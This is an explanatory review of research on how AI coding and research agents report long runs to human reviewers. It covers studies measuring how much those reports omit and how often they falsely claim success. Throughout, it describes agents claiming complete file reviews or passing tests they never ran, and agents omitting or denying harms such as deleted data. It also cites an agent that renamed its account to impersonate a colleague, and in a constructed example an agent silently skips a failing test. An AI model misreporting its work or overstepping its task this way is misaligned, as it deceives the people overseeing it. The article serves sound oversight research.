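# Summarizing long AI agent runs for human reviewers, and what the summaries leave out

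## What an agent run records and what its reviewer has to decide

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools. It reads and edits files, runs commands or opens web pages, and uses each result to choose its next call. A run is one execution of one task, from the request to the final message, and a step is one tool call with its result. A run can take dozens or hundreds of steps. The reviewer, who accepts or rejects the outcome, seldom reads them all and instead works from a report, a condensed account of the run. The agent usually writes the report as its last message, but another model or a fixed program can also write one.

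A summary's quality depends on the material it condenses and on what the reviewer needs to find out. Most of what researchers know about either comes from programming, because many programmers have adopted agents and some have published their session records.

### The parts of a log

The software around the agent (developers call it the harness or scaffold) keeps a log while the run goes on. Papers also call this record a trajectory or a trace. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, describe a large public collection of such logs: by September 2026 it held almost 18,000 coding sessions from more than 700 code repositories, whose developers had opted in to a tool that saves each session automatically. A typical log has these parts:

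- The request, which the user types, along with any later corrections.
- The stated plan, which the agent writes, either as prose or as entries in a task list.
- The tool calls. The agent composes each one (the command, the file name, the new text); the harness executes and records it.
- The results: file contents, test output, error messages, web pages. These come from the computer or the network.
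- The commentary, meaning the agent's remarks between calls and, where the model exposes it, its reasoning.
- The final message, which is a self-report when the agent uses it to describe its own work.

The harness writes the log, but the agent writes the plan, commentary and final message recorded in it. The plan is evidence of what the agent said it would do, while a tool call and its result are evidence of what the computer did. Tool calls still need careful reading because the agent chose them. For example, a test command that returns "passed" covers only the tests the agent picked.

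Logs also have gaps. In *SWE-chat*, about 6,600 of the almost 18,000 sessions have reasoning traces. In 48% of the sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the agent handed at least one task to a second agent, whose steps are in a separate transcript. The final message can also come from the harness instead of an agent. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, scanned a public corpus of failed runs and found that the model provider's content filter had stopped the coordinating agent in 26 of 58 runs of one multi-agent system. The harness then issued a final answer that no agent had produced.

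The length of a log depends on the work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) reports a median of 59 tool calls per coding session, against four claims (checkable statements) in the closing report, though a session is a whole conversation and may include several requests. Web research produces more text. The 1,243 failed search runs collected in *SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) average 73 messages and 65,100 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and tools returned three quarters of those tokens. At the usual rate of three words to four tokens, the average run is nearly 49,000 words long, or more than three hours of reading. Near the upper end, one run in *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a benchmark in which a simulated user supervises a coding agent, took over 1,000 steps, and the simulated user made 332 tool calls to inspect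 the work.

Most requests are far smaller than this. In Baumann and colleagues' data, Claude Code works for about 20 seconds on the median request and for under a minute and a half on nine out of ten. A reviewer can follow a run that short without much help, but for a long run, what the reviewer knows depends on the report.

### Four questions

Before accepting a run, a reviewer has to decide whether the result is right, whether the agent reached it in an acceptable way, whether anything else changed, and what remains undone. Reviewers do not always treat these as separate questions.

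Wang and colleagues' formal definitions show why it is useful to separate completing a task from complying with policy. They describe a task by an outcome condition *G*, a set of invariants *I* (things that must stay true), a set of authorized actions *A*, and a budget *B*. A run is a sequence of states, actions and observed results, *x*₀, *a*₀, *o*₁, *x*₁ and so on up to a last state *x*ₜ. The agent has completed the task if *G* holds in *x*ₜ. What they call policy-compliant completion also requires every action to belong to *A* and every invariant in *I* to hold wherever it applies.

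Whether the result is right therefore depends only on the final state, so a reviewer can in principle judge it by examining the product without opening the log. Whether the route was acceptable depends on every action, so one unauthorized step makes it unacceptable, and the finished product may show no sign of that step. Comparing the files before and after the run will reveal some side effects, such as an unwanted edit, but not others, such as a message the agent sent or a record it altered on someone else's server. Wang and colleagues allow for a run that ends safely without completing the task, because the agent abstains or hands the matter to a person. The reviewer of such a run most needs a list of what is unfinished.

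The running example is a released log from a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, over the company chat where a code repository was, then clone the repository and start a server. Logged in to the chat as an administrator, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A reviewer who checks only whether the server is running will correctly find that it isn't, and may restart the task with the account still renamed. Of the agent's 98 actions, only the renaming and the misdirected message changed anything outside the agent.

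What developers complain about falls along similar lines. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, had a language model search 20,574 real coding sessions for episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. They kept 16,118 episodes after a filtering pass, and human annotators judged 93% of a sample of 200 to be genuine. An episode can carry several labels:

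| Reviewer's question | Corresponding complaint | Share of episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Is the result right? | Agent misread the request | 27% |
| | Faulty code | 18% |
| Was the route acceptable? | Agent broke an explicit instruction | 38% |
| Did anything else change? | Agent acted beyond the request | 10% |
| What remains undone? | Agent misreported the state of its work | 23% |

The pairing with the questions is approximate. The table counts an episode only if the developer noticed the problem and objected in the conversation, so it omits side effects that nobody spotted. Noticing still matters, because the agent fixed the problem without a prompt from the developer in only 3% of the 1,504 episodes whose resolution is visible in the log.

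### How developers read runs

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they keep coding agents in check. The developers described setting limits before the task, such as a list of things the agent must never delete, drafting a plan with the agent, watching it run, and reviewing its output. Reviewing came up most. Watching was rare, and most participants never looked at the agent's reasoning unprompted. The researchers suspect this is because, on production code, participants mostly gave the agent small jobs that took it about a minute or less.

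The developers found review hard because there was a lot of code, they had not written it, and it was slow to read. After each correction they went back over the whole change, since the agent might have touched other places too. So they took shortcuts. Several treated the plan as a faithful account of the work. One of them looks at the plan and says of the rest, "I don't care what it does in between." Others relied on the tests, and one argued that with good enough tests nobody would need to open the source folder. People deferred to the agent in unfamiliar territory, and one participant shipped a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month before.

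Skimming was also common. Some developers glanced over the list of functions in the new code. One checked that the agent's closing summary agreed with the reasoning it had written during the run. Because the agent wrote both texts, this check can catch an agent that contradicts itself, but not one that is consistently wrong about what it did.

Not everyone worked like this. One participant reads and approves every line that goes into a larger system, and others relaxed their scrutiny only for prototypes. Dhanorkar and colleagues call the shortcuts necessary adaptations rather than laziness, which seems fair for one-minute tasks. It is less clear that the same habits are adequate for a run of several hundred steps, and they name longer tasks as a gap in their evidence. Their sample is also narrow. Of the 17 participants, 12 work at the researchers' own company, Microsoft, and most are at firms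 where the cost of running agents hardly matters.

In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) observed people at work, but only four of them, all engineers at a large software company in the Philippines. Each used Cline, an open-source coding agent, to write a script that finds a particular Excel workbook in a folder and copies data out of it. The engineers were attentive while the agent planned. Three of them checked the files first and later closely read the conversation behind the plan, which the fourth only skimmed. Once the agent began to generate code and call tools, two of them looked away from the laptop until it produced results or asked something. A third made the remark quoted in the paper's title. At the end, the engineers checked the Excel file but mostly did not check the code. Only the engineer who saw errors in the file gave the agent clearer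 instructions.

Immediately afterwards, the engineers answered questions about the code without being able to look at it. None could say how many functions the script had, and two of the four could reliably summarize what the first function did. Asking for the number of functions is a harsh test, since a person can responsibly accept a short script without counting them. How the engineers checked the script is more informative. They relied on the easiest check that could confirm success and looked deeper only when it failed. The study had four participants, one small task and an experimenter in the room, so it can illustrate this pattern but cannot show how common it is.

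In the Claude Code sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied, users interrupt the agent or push back on half of all prompts. They object to things they can see, so the problems they miss are more likely to lie in steps that leave the visible output intact.

### A constructed example: the date bug

The following run and its numbers are invented, but the kinds of problems in its steps are common.

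A company has a program that imports CSV files, which are plain-text tables with commas between the columns. The importer gets some dates wrong. The user asks an agent to fix the date bug without breaking anything else. The agent states a plan that ends with a run of the full test suite, the collection of automatic checks for the whole program. It then takes 60 steps: 34 reads, 9 edits, 15 commands and 2 network calls. Most of them are routine. These are the ones a reviewer might care about:

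| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| 23 | The agent runs the full test suite: 212 tests pass and 3 fail. Later edits address two of the failures. |
| 31 | The agent marks the third failing test, which covers the export function, as skipped. |
| 38 | The agent assumes that ambiguous dates put the day first. |
| 44 | The agent deletes a cache folder that nobody mentioned. |
| 52 | The agent runs only the 18 importer tests, and they pass. |
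| Final message | The agent claims that it found the cause, changed the parser (the code that interprets the dates), added two tests, and that all tests pass. |

Whether the result is right depends on step 38. The entry 03/04/2026 means 3 April to a British office and 4 March to an American one, and nothing in the program shows which office the files come from. The user probably knows. The agent could have asked, but agents seldom do. In the *SWE-chat* data, Claude Code stops to ask the user a question in about 3% of turns.

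Step 31 concerns the agent's route. The export test may have been broken for months, or the agent's edits may have broken it. The reviewer would want to know which, because the request was to break nothing else. Step 44 is a side effect, possibly harmless because programs normally rebuild their caches. But version control, which tracks changes to source files, usually ignores cache folders, so the list of changed files would not include the deletion. The agent did not do the full test run it had planned for the end, so its claim that all tests pass is based on 18 of more than 200 tests.

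The shortcuts from the interviews work badly here. A developer who relies on the plan will believe that the full suite ran last. Someone who goes by test results will read that everything passes. A reviewer who skims the code changes could find the skipped test, but only if they look at the test files as well as the parser. A reviewer who opens the output, as the four engineers did, will import a sample file and find correct dates wherever the day is later than the 12th.

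## What agents' own reports leave out

In the date-bug run, the agent took 60 steps and described them in four claims, which is about the usual proportion. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured how much of a session an agent's closing message covers, using 5,851 sessions with 355,942 tool calls from an early release of SWE-chat. Claude Code accounts for 83% of the sessions, so the results mostly describe one product.

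### Comparing the plan, the log and the self-report

The study compares three records of each session: the agent's stated plan, the log, and the agent's last message, which serves as its self-report. Only the log comes from the harness, so the researchers use it to check the other two.

Prose is hard to compare directly with tool calls, so the researchers sorted the contents of the log, the plan and the report into six types of action. They classified the log by tool name and command, and the plan and report by key words.

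| Action type | What it covers | Steps in the date-bug run |
|---|---|---|
| READ | Opening files, searching | 34 |
| WRITE | Creating or editing files | 9 |
| EXECUTE | Running commands, tests or builds | 15 |
| NETWORK | Fetching something from the network | 2 |
| ORCHESTRATE | Managing task lists and second agents | 0 |
| OTHER | Everything else | 0 |

A language model then picked out the separate intentions in each plan and claims in each self-report. Of the claims, 63% concern something the agent did, 32% a result such as a fixed bug, and 5% something the agent left alone.

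To see which steps a report covers, the researchers paired each claim with at most one step. If a claim named a file or command, a program paired it with the first step that had that name in its target. A model paired the remaining claims, about half of the total. The model also judged whether the log supports each claim, but its verdicts failed a hand check because they were too lenient, so the researchers draw no conclusion about the share of false claims. Leniency can only add pairings, so the true omission rate may be higher than reported.

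With *L* for the log and *R* for the self-report, the omission rate is

Om(*L*, *R*) = 1 − (number of steps in *L* that some claim in *R* matches) / |*L*|

where |*L*| is the number of steps in the log. A report that refers to every step scores 0, and a report that refers to none scores 1.

### How much of the work reports mention

Mean omission was 0.906 in the 5,115 sessions that had both a log and a usable self-report, so the average report referred to about one step in eleven. The median was higher, at 0.949, because short sessions pull the mean down. A few claims cover a larger share of a short log.

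Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich write in their abstract that omission did not depend on whether the session later needed human correction, but their regression shows a small dependence. Omission was 1.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 0.6 to 2.5) when the developer later changed or removed lines the agent had written, after adjustment for session length and the number of actions and claims. In a session of median length (59 steps), that is about one more unmentioned step. The difference is statistically clear but far too small for a reviewer to notice, so a thin report does not indicate that the work will need fixing.

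The researchers also gave a language model each report alone and asked it to list the actions that the report implied, without adding steps that a competent agent would probably have taken. They scored each list against the log by F1, which combines precision (the share of listed actions that are in the log) and recall (the share of logged actions that are on the list). The mean F1 was 0.202 and the median was 0.143.

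If everything on the reader's list is correct, an F1 of 0.202 corresponds to a recall of only 11%, so they are too generous in interpreting it as a reader recovering about a fifth of the actions. The report's length also limits the score. A reader who correctly lists the four things that a typical report mentions gets 2 × 4 / (4 + 59) = 0.127 against a log of 59 steps. The reconstruction test therefore mostly confirms that reports are short.

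### Drift toward the plan

The study's other question is whether a report describes what the agent did or what it had said it would do. The researchers first measured how far the agent departed from its plan *P*:

Div(*P*, *L*) = 1 − LCS(*P*, *L*) / |*P*|

LCS is the length of the longest common subsequence, the longest series of action types that occurs in both records in the same order, with gaps allowed. Divergence is 0 if the log contains every planned step in the planned order and 1 if it contains none of them. Mean divergence was 0.357 in the 2,646 sessions with a recoverable plan, and agents dropped about 28% of their planned steps. Developers were no more likely to rewrite an agent's code when the agent had departed from its plan, so changing course is a normal part of the work.

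They then measured how well the report fits inside each of the other two records, and took the difference:

C(*R*, *X*) = LCS(*R*, *X*) / |*R*|

Rep(*R*) = C(*R*, *P*) − C(*R*, *L*)

C is the share of the report's actions that record *X*, either the plan or the log, contains in the same order. Repair is C for the plan minus C for the log. It ranges from −1 to 1, and a positive value means that the report resembles the plan more than the log.

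Most reports show no such lean. Across 2,327 sessions, the repair index had a median of zero and was positive in 39%. But repair rose with divergence from the plan (Spearman rank correlation 0.548). On the fitted regression line, a report on a session that dropped its whole plan scores 0.771 higher than a report on one that kept to it. Adjusting for the lengths of the three records barely changed this estimate. Several developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues took the plan as a faithful account of the work. A developer who does this may find that the closing message agrees with the plan partly because the agent strayed from it.

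Another possible explanation is that the log is incomplete. Divergence and repair both compare the agent's text with the log. If the log is missing steps, for instance because a second agent carried them out in a separate transcript, neither the plan nor the report will match it well, and both numbers will rise even without drift.

Six action types are also too few to capture what went wrong in the date-bug run, where the agent reported that all tests pass without doing a final run of the full suite. Suppose its plan was to find the cause, fix the parser and run the full test suite, which is READ, WRITE, EXECUTE. The log contains those types in that order, so divergence is 0. The report's four claims become READ, WRITE, WRITE, EXECUTE. All four fit the log and three fit the plan, so repair is 0.75 − 1 = −0.25. By these measures, the agent followed its plan and described what it did, even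 though it skipped the plan's last step.

### The omission rate of the date-bug run

Each of the agent's four claims can match at most one step, so the report refers to at most 4 of 60 steps. Its omission rate is at least 1 − 4/60 = 0.933, close to the median in the study.

The report omits all three consequential steps. The agent did not mention that it skipped the export test at step 31 or deleted the cache folder at step 44, and its claim that all tests pass gives the reviewer no reason to look for a skipped one. The omission rate could still count step 38 as reported, because the matching program could pair the claim about the parser with the edit made there. The reviewer would still not know that the agent had guessed the order of day and month.

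If the agent had added three sentences naming three files it had read, its report would have referred to 7 of 60 steps, and omission would have fallen to 0.883. Three sentences describing steps 31, 38 and 44 would have lowered omission by the same amount, but only these would have helped the reviewer.

### Problems with the measure

Each claim in a report matches at most one step, so the omission rate cannot fall below one minus the ratio of claims to steps. For four claims and 59 steps, that minimum is 0.932, and the median report's rate is only slightly higher, at 0.949. The high median is largely a result of writing four claims about a long session, as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich partly acknowledge. Covering every step would take at least 59 claims, which is more than a reviewer would want.

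The comparison is also uneven because the self-report is the last message of a session, while the log covers the whole session. The current SWE-chat figures from Baumann and colleagues work out to about 13 user prompts per session and 9 tool calls per prompt. An agent answering the thirteenth prompt has no reason to describe its work on the first twelve, and the user has presumably seen those replies.

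In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much agents' reports omit. They had agents work on 37 real bug reports from Python projects in four stages, with a report after each: investigate, fix, test, and assess the remaining risk. From the full record they generated 4,799 questions about the state of the work, keeping only those that could be at least partly answered from that record. A model answering these questions scored 23.9% with the latest report alone, 52.0% with all reports so far, and 92.7% with the full record. A user who reads every report therefore learns roughly twice as much as someone who reads only the last one, but still misses a lot.

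Length does not explain all of this. When Xu and colleagues gave a model access to the full record and had it rewrite the reports at about the same total length, scores rose by about eight points.

File reads that no reviewer needs to hear about also cannot alone account for an omission rate of 0.906. In the SWE-chat data, the dedicated tools for reading and searching make up 23% of tool calls, and shell commands for handling files, many of which only list or print something, add another 12%. Even if half of all steps were reads and every claim referred to some other kind of step, reports would still leave out about 80% of the steps that weren't reads.

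The omission rate counts all steps equally, so it does not show which omitted steps matter. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich counted 1,148 irreversible commands in the logs, such as forced pushes and recursive deletions. They do not report how many of these the agents mentioned, which would have been the study's most useful number for a reviewer.

The reader in both studies was a language model. A developer who knows the project could infer more from a short message, or could skim it and take in less. Both studies also cover only programming. The researchers looked for a collection of runs on other kinds of work, but one candidate recorded only the type and screen position of each action and had no text written by the agent to compare.

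### Omissions that would change the decision

An omission matters if the missing step would change the reviewer's decision and the reviewer can't easily learn of it another way. In the date-bug run, the deleted folder is the hardest of the three steps to discover, since only the log shows it. But the day-first assumption is probably the most harmful, because it looks plausible in the changed code and can put wrong dates into the company's data without causing an error.

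One way to make the omission rate reflect this is to weight the steps. The weights can be borrowed from *Recursive Governance* (2026), which scores how risky a company's agents are by the tools they can use. It gives 0.5 to tools that only read internal data, 1.0 to tools that only read external data, 2.5 to reversible writes and 5.0 to irreversible ones. In the date-bug run, the reads and the 14 commands other than the deletion would count 0.5 each, the network calls 1.0 each, the edits 2.5 each and the deletion 5.0. These weights sum to 53.5, and the weighted omission rate is one minus the share of that total from steps the report refers to.

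| Report on the date-bug run | Omission | Weighted omission |
|---|---|---|
| As the agent wrote it | 0.933 | 0.888 |
| With three more sentences on files it read | 0.883 | 0.860 |
| With three more sentences on steps 31, 38 and 44 | 0.883 | 0.701 |

The weighted rate separates the useful additions from the useless ones. But it counts the deletion of a cache as twice as serious as the date assumption, because the weights depend on the tool and not on what the agent did with it. Fixed weights can flag a deletion but cannot show which of nine edits contains a guess about the user's data, so someone has to judge the content of each step.

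Of the 2026 work on reports, Xu and colleagues come closest to such a judgment. They had a model rate every fact in the record from 1 (trivial) to 3 (its absence could change the user's instructions or judgment), and they asked no questions about the trivial facts. For a sample of questions, two models also labeled whether the answer would matter to a supervisor's next decision. On the 125 questions that both considered relevant, the reader scored 55.3% with the reports and 91.4% with the full record. That gap of 36 points was smaller than the gap of about 50 points on questions labeled irrelevant, which suggests that agents favor the facts that matter. For one of the two labelers, however, the ordering reverses once the sample is reweighted to match the full set. In a simulation, a model acting as supervisor changed its instructions more often after learning a fact missing from the reports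 than after hearing one it already had, by 19 points. Models, not people, made these relevance judgments and gave these instructions.

In one case from the same study, an agent working on Django, a web framework, found that on sites with certain custom user accounts, a password change followed by a visit from another device could cause a server error instead of a normal logout. Its reports did not convey the condition, even though the user had asked it to assess remaining risks.

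Reports often mention a matter in too little detail for a reader to answer questions about it. Two people examined 195 facts that the model reader had failed to recover from the reports. By their weighted estimates, 55% to 59% of the shortfall came from matters that the reports mentioned without enough detail, and 34% to 42% from matters they did not mention. Adding a brief mention to a report made no detectable difference to the reader's answers. Adding evidence from the log raised scores by 19 points, although the researchers could see the correct answers when they chose that evidence. The omission rate gives full credit for a bare mention, so it makes the reports look more informative than they are.

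Other researchers have identified sessions where an agent caused harm, then checked whether the agent reported it. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 96 publicly reported incidents, including deleted databases, misdirected payments and leaked files, as offline simulations. A program checked the final state for harm. Among the sessions where harm occurred, the agent's final message omitted or denied it in 77 of 136 with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 18 of 49 with GPT-5.6-luna.

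Some of these agents probably did not know what they had done. A model that read 164 harmful sessions found none in which the agent had named the hazard before acting, although in 64 of them the agent had already seen output that showed it. In other cases, the agent notices the risk but leaves it out of its report. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) covers runs in which a program can load a planted file instead of the software library with the same name. The agent expressed awareness of the risk at some point in 46 of the 62 runs where the planted code executed, but it mentioned the security problem in only 13 final reports. Better reports can include the risks an agent noticed, but a reader has to spot the ones it missed.

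Results from databases are more favorable. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, ran small open-weight models on administrative tasks and found that at least 4% of the reports on damaging runs missed or denied the change. The true figure is higher because the scorer also passed some misleading reports. Missing reports were more common. In 17% of damaging runs, the agent used up its limit of 15 turns before writing one. The 4% also comes from an easier test than the figures for the rebuilt incidents, since an agent can report a change without reporting the harm. In one task, the user asks for the removal of everything except five named tables, and some agents also removed a backup copy of the orders. An agent that lists the removed tables has described the change, but a reviewer may not realize that the backup is gone.

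The same thing happens when agents break rules. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) classifies agents' final reports after a rule violation by how they treat it. Of 99 such reports from five of the models that broke rules most often, only 2 left out the violation, while 35 described the action without calling it a violation and 44 claimed that the agent had complied. Counting omitted steps would reveal almost no problem in the 35 reports that described the action.

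The omission rate counts only steps in the log, so it excludes work the agent never did. The missing final test run in the date-bug example does not affect its score of 0.933. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents on reviewing tasks left at least one required file unread in 68% of runs, and that most reports on those runs were misleading about the unread files.

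Agents' reports often leave out how little a check covered. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a session in which the agent tested a plugin's startup with a mock client, a stand-in for the real program, in 19 milliseconds. The agent assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but the user's next attempt hung. The paper suggests reporting only the test, the mock client and the time. That wording is no longer than the assurance, and it would have let the user see that nobody had tried the real program. In the date-bug run, the equivalent would be "the 18 importer tests pass; I skipped the export test and have not rerun the full suite." The paper offers such wording as a design proposal and has not tested whether it changes what recipients decide.

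## False claims of success in agents' own reports

A report can leave out most of a run and still contain only true statements. In the date-bug run, however, the agent also wrote that all tests pass, although its last test run covered only the importer tests. The claim may be true, but neither the agent nor the reviewer can tell from the log.

In 2026, several research groups measured how often agents falsely claim success. Most of the errors they found made the work look more complete or successful than it was.

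### Claims to have read every file

Checking whether an agent opened a file is fairly easy, because the log contains whatever its tools returned. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* uses this in OverclaimBench, a set of five reviewing jobs. Three involve examining code: auditing the security of a billing service, reviewing the configuration of a company's cloud infrastructure, and deciding whether a payments service is ready for release. The other two are checking a collection of mathematical proofs and turning a software team's backlog into a plan. Each job involves between 100 and 519 files, and the agent has to deliver a one-page brief and say how it scoped its review.

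Eight proprietary models did the jobs in their makers' own programs, and four open-weight models, which anyone can download, did them in Claude Code. The files for every job fit within each proprietary model's working memory, so a memory limit cannot explain why any of those models skipped a file. The researchers ran each model 20 times on each job. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code jobs, which left 1,140 runs.

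A program computed coverage from the tool results, counting a file as touched if the agent saw even one line that appears in no other file. For each incomplete review, the language model Claude Opus 4.8 compared the brief and the final message with the list of untouched files and judged whether the agent had admitted the gap, not mentioned it, or claimed a complete review. The researchers also planted one to four defects in each job, such as a fraud alarm with its response switched off, and recorded which lines an agent must read to find each one.

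| What the agent did and reported | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 (32.1%) | 32.4% |
| Skipped files and admitted it | 152 (13.3%) | 76.8% |
| Skipped files and did not mention it | 213 (18.7%) | 42.0% |
| Skipped files and claimed a complete review | 409 (35.9%) | 58.2% |

Agents skipped files in 67.9% of runs. Of the reports on those runs, 80.4% were misleading, with 52.8% claiming a complete review and 27.5% not mentioning the skipped files, although the prompt had asked about scope. The misleading share ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna, and more capable models within the same family did no better. Models also misled in different ways. Grok-4.6 claimed a complete review in only 10% of its incomplete runs but did not mention the skipped files in 66%.

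In one proof review, Claude Sonnet 5 reported that it had read all 240 proofs in full, but it had opened only one. Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read all 221 modules of the payments service, "not a sample", after opening 175. Other reports were accurate but misleading. GPT-5.6-terra correctly wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but it had not opened 85 of them, and compiling a file does not show the model its contents.

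Skipping files is not a fault in itself. A person writing a one-page brief might also search for likely problems and read only those parts. The benchmark allows for this by counting agents that described such an approach as having admitted that they skipped files.

The agents that admitted gaps missed the most defects, so an honest report doesn't indicate thorough work. Most misses occurred because agents had not read the relevant code. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had read all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they had not. False claims instead affect what the reviewer does next. A reviewer who learns that the agent read half the files can have someone check the rest, but one who believes that it read everything has no reason to look further.

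An agent may truthfully report touching every file but have read only part of their contents. In 17.8% of the runs that touched every file, the agent read less than half of the lines. An agent can also read a passage without checking it. When the researchers gave a model a single defective proof and asked for the usual sign-off, the runs that approved it restated the faulty step in its correct textbook form, without noting the change. In the same reports, the model stated that every step was justified, although the faulty step was the only one in the file without a justification. Reviewers cannot detect this from a log showing that the agent opened the file.

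The measurement's two weak points are the model that judged the reports and the choice of jobs. The model judged each incomplete run eight times and gave the same verdict every time for 91% of them. Most of the splits were between silence and an explicit claim, both of which count as misleading. The judge is therefore consistent, but a person might not agree with it. There are only five jobs, which the researchers developed mainly by testing Claude Opus. They made the jobs large because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims, so the percentages describe long, tedious reviews and not agents' work in general.

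### Reports on work that other agents did

Many harnesses let an agent start subagents, which do part of the job and send back a summary. The same researchers also tested whether dividing the reading among subagents makes reports more accurate. Three Claude models and three GPT-5.6 models each did all five jobs 20 times with instructions to use subagents for substantial parts of the work, and 20 times with instructions to do everything themselves, for a total of 1,200 runs.

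| | No subagents | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Files touched (average per run) | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Lines read (average per run) | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading reports among the incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |

Delegating to subagents improved the work considerably. The researchers conclude that it did not improve honesty, because a larger share of the remaining incomplete reviews misled the reader. The total number of misleading reports also matters, because a reader does not know whether the review behind a report was complete. Multiplying the last two rows gives 276 misleading reports out of 600 without subagents and 183 with them. With subagents, the number of runs in which the agent admitted a gap also fell, from 66 to 12.

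One possible reason is that the agent writing the report knew about the files mainly from what its subagents sent back. OverclaimBench pools everything that any of the agents read, so it can count a report as false when the agent that wrote it was repeating a subagent's mistake. The reader gets wrong information either way, but an agent that knows it skipped a file needs to say so, while one that repeats a subagent's claim needs to check it first. Anthropic acknowledges in its system card for Claude Opus 5 (its published account of how it tested the model) that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

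### Unfaithful claims in real sessions

OverclaimBench measures behavior on tasks that researchers designed. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* uses real SWE-chat sessions to study what agents get wrong in their reports and how often.

Misreported work made up a growing share of the episodes that Tang and colleagues had collected. To classify the errors, the researchers took 1,221 annotations of misreported work and kept the cases in which the developer had challenged a claim and the agent had then admitted that it was wrong or unsupported. Two of the researchers independently sorted 339 claims from 258 cases into eleven types within four categories. Their agreement was reasonably good, with an average Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.757.

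| Category | Types of claim, with the number of each | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | Calls the work complete when a part is missing or wrong (110); promises behavior under a condition that the code does not handle (71); treats an intermediate result as proof that the whole thing works (56) | 69.3% |
| Misreported observations | Wrong result of a check (21); wrong account of the agent's actions (13); wrong numbers (11) | 13.3% |
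| Faulty technical explanations | States a cause without evidence that singles it out (25); states a wrong rule about how a tool behaves (17) | 12.4% |
| Misattributed evidence | Credits a result to the wrong object (13), the wrong version (12) or the wrong source (3) | 8.3% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a claim can belong to several types. In the date-bug run, the agent's claim that all tests pass would fall into the largest category.

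Agents don't typically invent these successes outright. In one case, an agent had to update a pull request (a proposal to merge changes into a project) from a branch in the contributor's fork (their own copy of the repository). The agent merged the changes, ran 225 tests, all of which passed, pushed the result and reported "Done." But it had pushed to a new branch in the main repository, so the pull request was unchanged. The developer noticed because the pull request's page still showed conflicts. The agent tried again with a different branch name, which also had no effect. It then worked out that it had been pushing to the wrong repository, pushed the merge to the fork, and confirmed that the pull request was ready to merge.

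In another case, an agent pushed a fix and told the developer that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The health check was real, but it was for an earlier version of the code. Later checks found the old version, without the fix, still running and the new build not yet started.

Both agents had the evidence a careful reviewer would ask for, passing tests and a healthy service, but it was for the wrong branch or version. Without reading any code, a reviewer would have caught the first error by comparing the destination of the push with the pull request, and the second by comparing the commit in the health check with the commit of the fix.

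The researchers' selection method probably affects the mix of categories, because they included a case only if a developer noticed the problem and the agent conceded it. Developers quickly complain about a feature that does not work, but a health check on the wrong version can go unnoticed for a long time. The 69.3% is therefore a share of the errors that developers caught, and misattributed evidence may be more common than the table suggests.

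To measure how common unfaithful claims are, the researchers took one report from each session in a random sample of SWE-chat sessions, rather than relying on complaints. One author compared the claims with the log and another verified the result. Of 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 of those contained two or more. The count includes claims that the evidence contradicts and claims that go beyond it, but excludes claims that the surviving records could not settle. The paper does not give a rate per claim, but the accuracy figures for FaithDetector, the researchers' program for checking reports against logs, imply that about 480 of 2,356 claims, or roughly one in five, were unfaithful.

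SWE-chat covers only public code, and it may be missing sessions whose output the developers abandoned. The numbers could be different for company code and other kinds of work.

Sorting out a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 further user turns and 12.7 minutes. The median was 5.6 minutes, but one in ten cases took more than 32. These times cover the agent's responses and commands, including work the task required anyway, such as the push to the right repository, but not the time the developer spent reading and typing. The figures also exclude false claims that nobody challenged, which may do more harm.

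### Claims of completion and admissions of failure

The incentive to misreport is strongest when a task is too hard for the agent. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents such tasks in *AgentSWE*, asking them to build another agent from a written description, add features to an existing one, or raise its score on a benchmark. The best of the five models tested averaged 19 points out of 100 on building from scratch.

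For the building and score-raising tasks, Wang and colleagues compared each agent's final report with its actions, the files it delivered and the feedback it had received. Of 61 final reports, 40 claimed completion and 21 admitted partial work or failure. Nine of the completion claims conflicted with these records, and none of the admissions did. If both kinds of report were equally likely to conflict with the records, the chance that all nine conflicts would fall among the completion claims would be under 2%.

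The nine reports contain several kinds of error. GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its finished program produced the required output on both practice cases, but it had never run the version it delivered. Qwen3.6 said a web-research agent was complete and validated and that all its citations resolved, one round after the grader had given both practice cases 5 points and found no matching citations. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported that two tasks had stayed at zero throughout, but its own record showed scores of 36 and 22 on one of them.

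Part of the asymmetry is built in, because an agent that admits failure makes fewer claims that a record could contradict. The count is also strict, since a report did not count as false merely because the product later failed on new cases. Such failures were common, and eleven of the building runs scored at least 90 on the practice cases but averaged 9.9 on the hidden ones. Some of the other 31 completion claims were probably true of the practice cases but misleading about the product.

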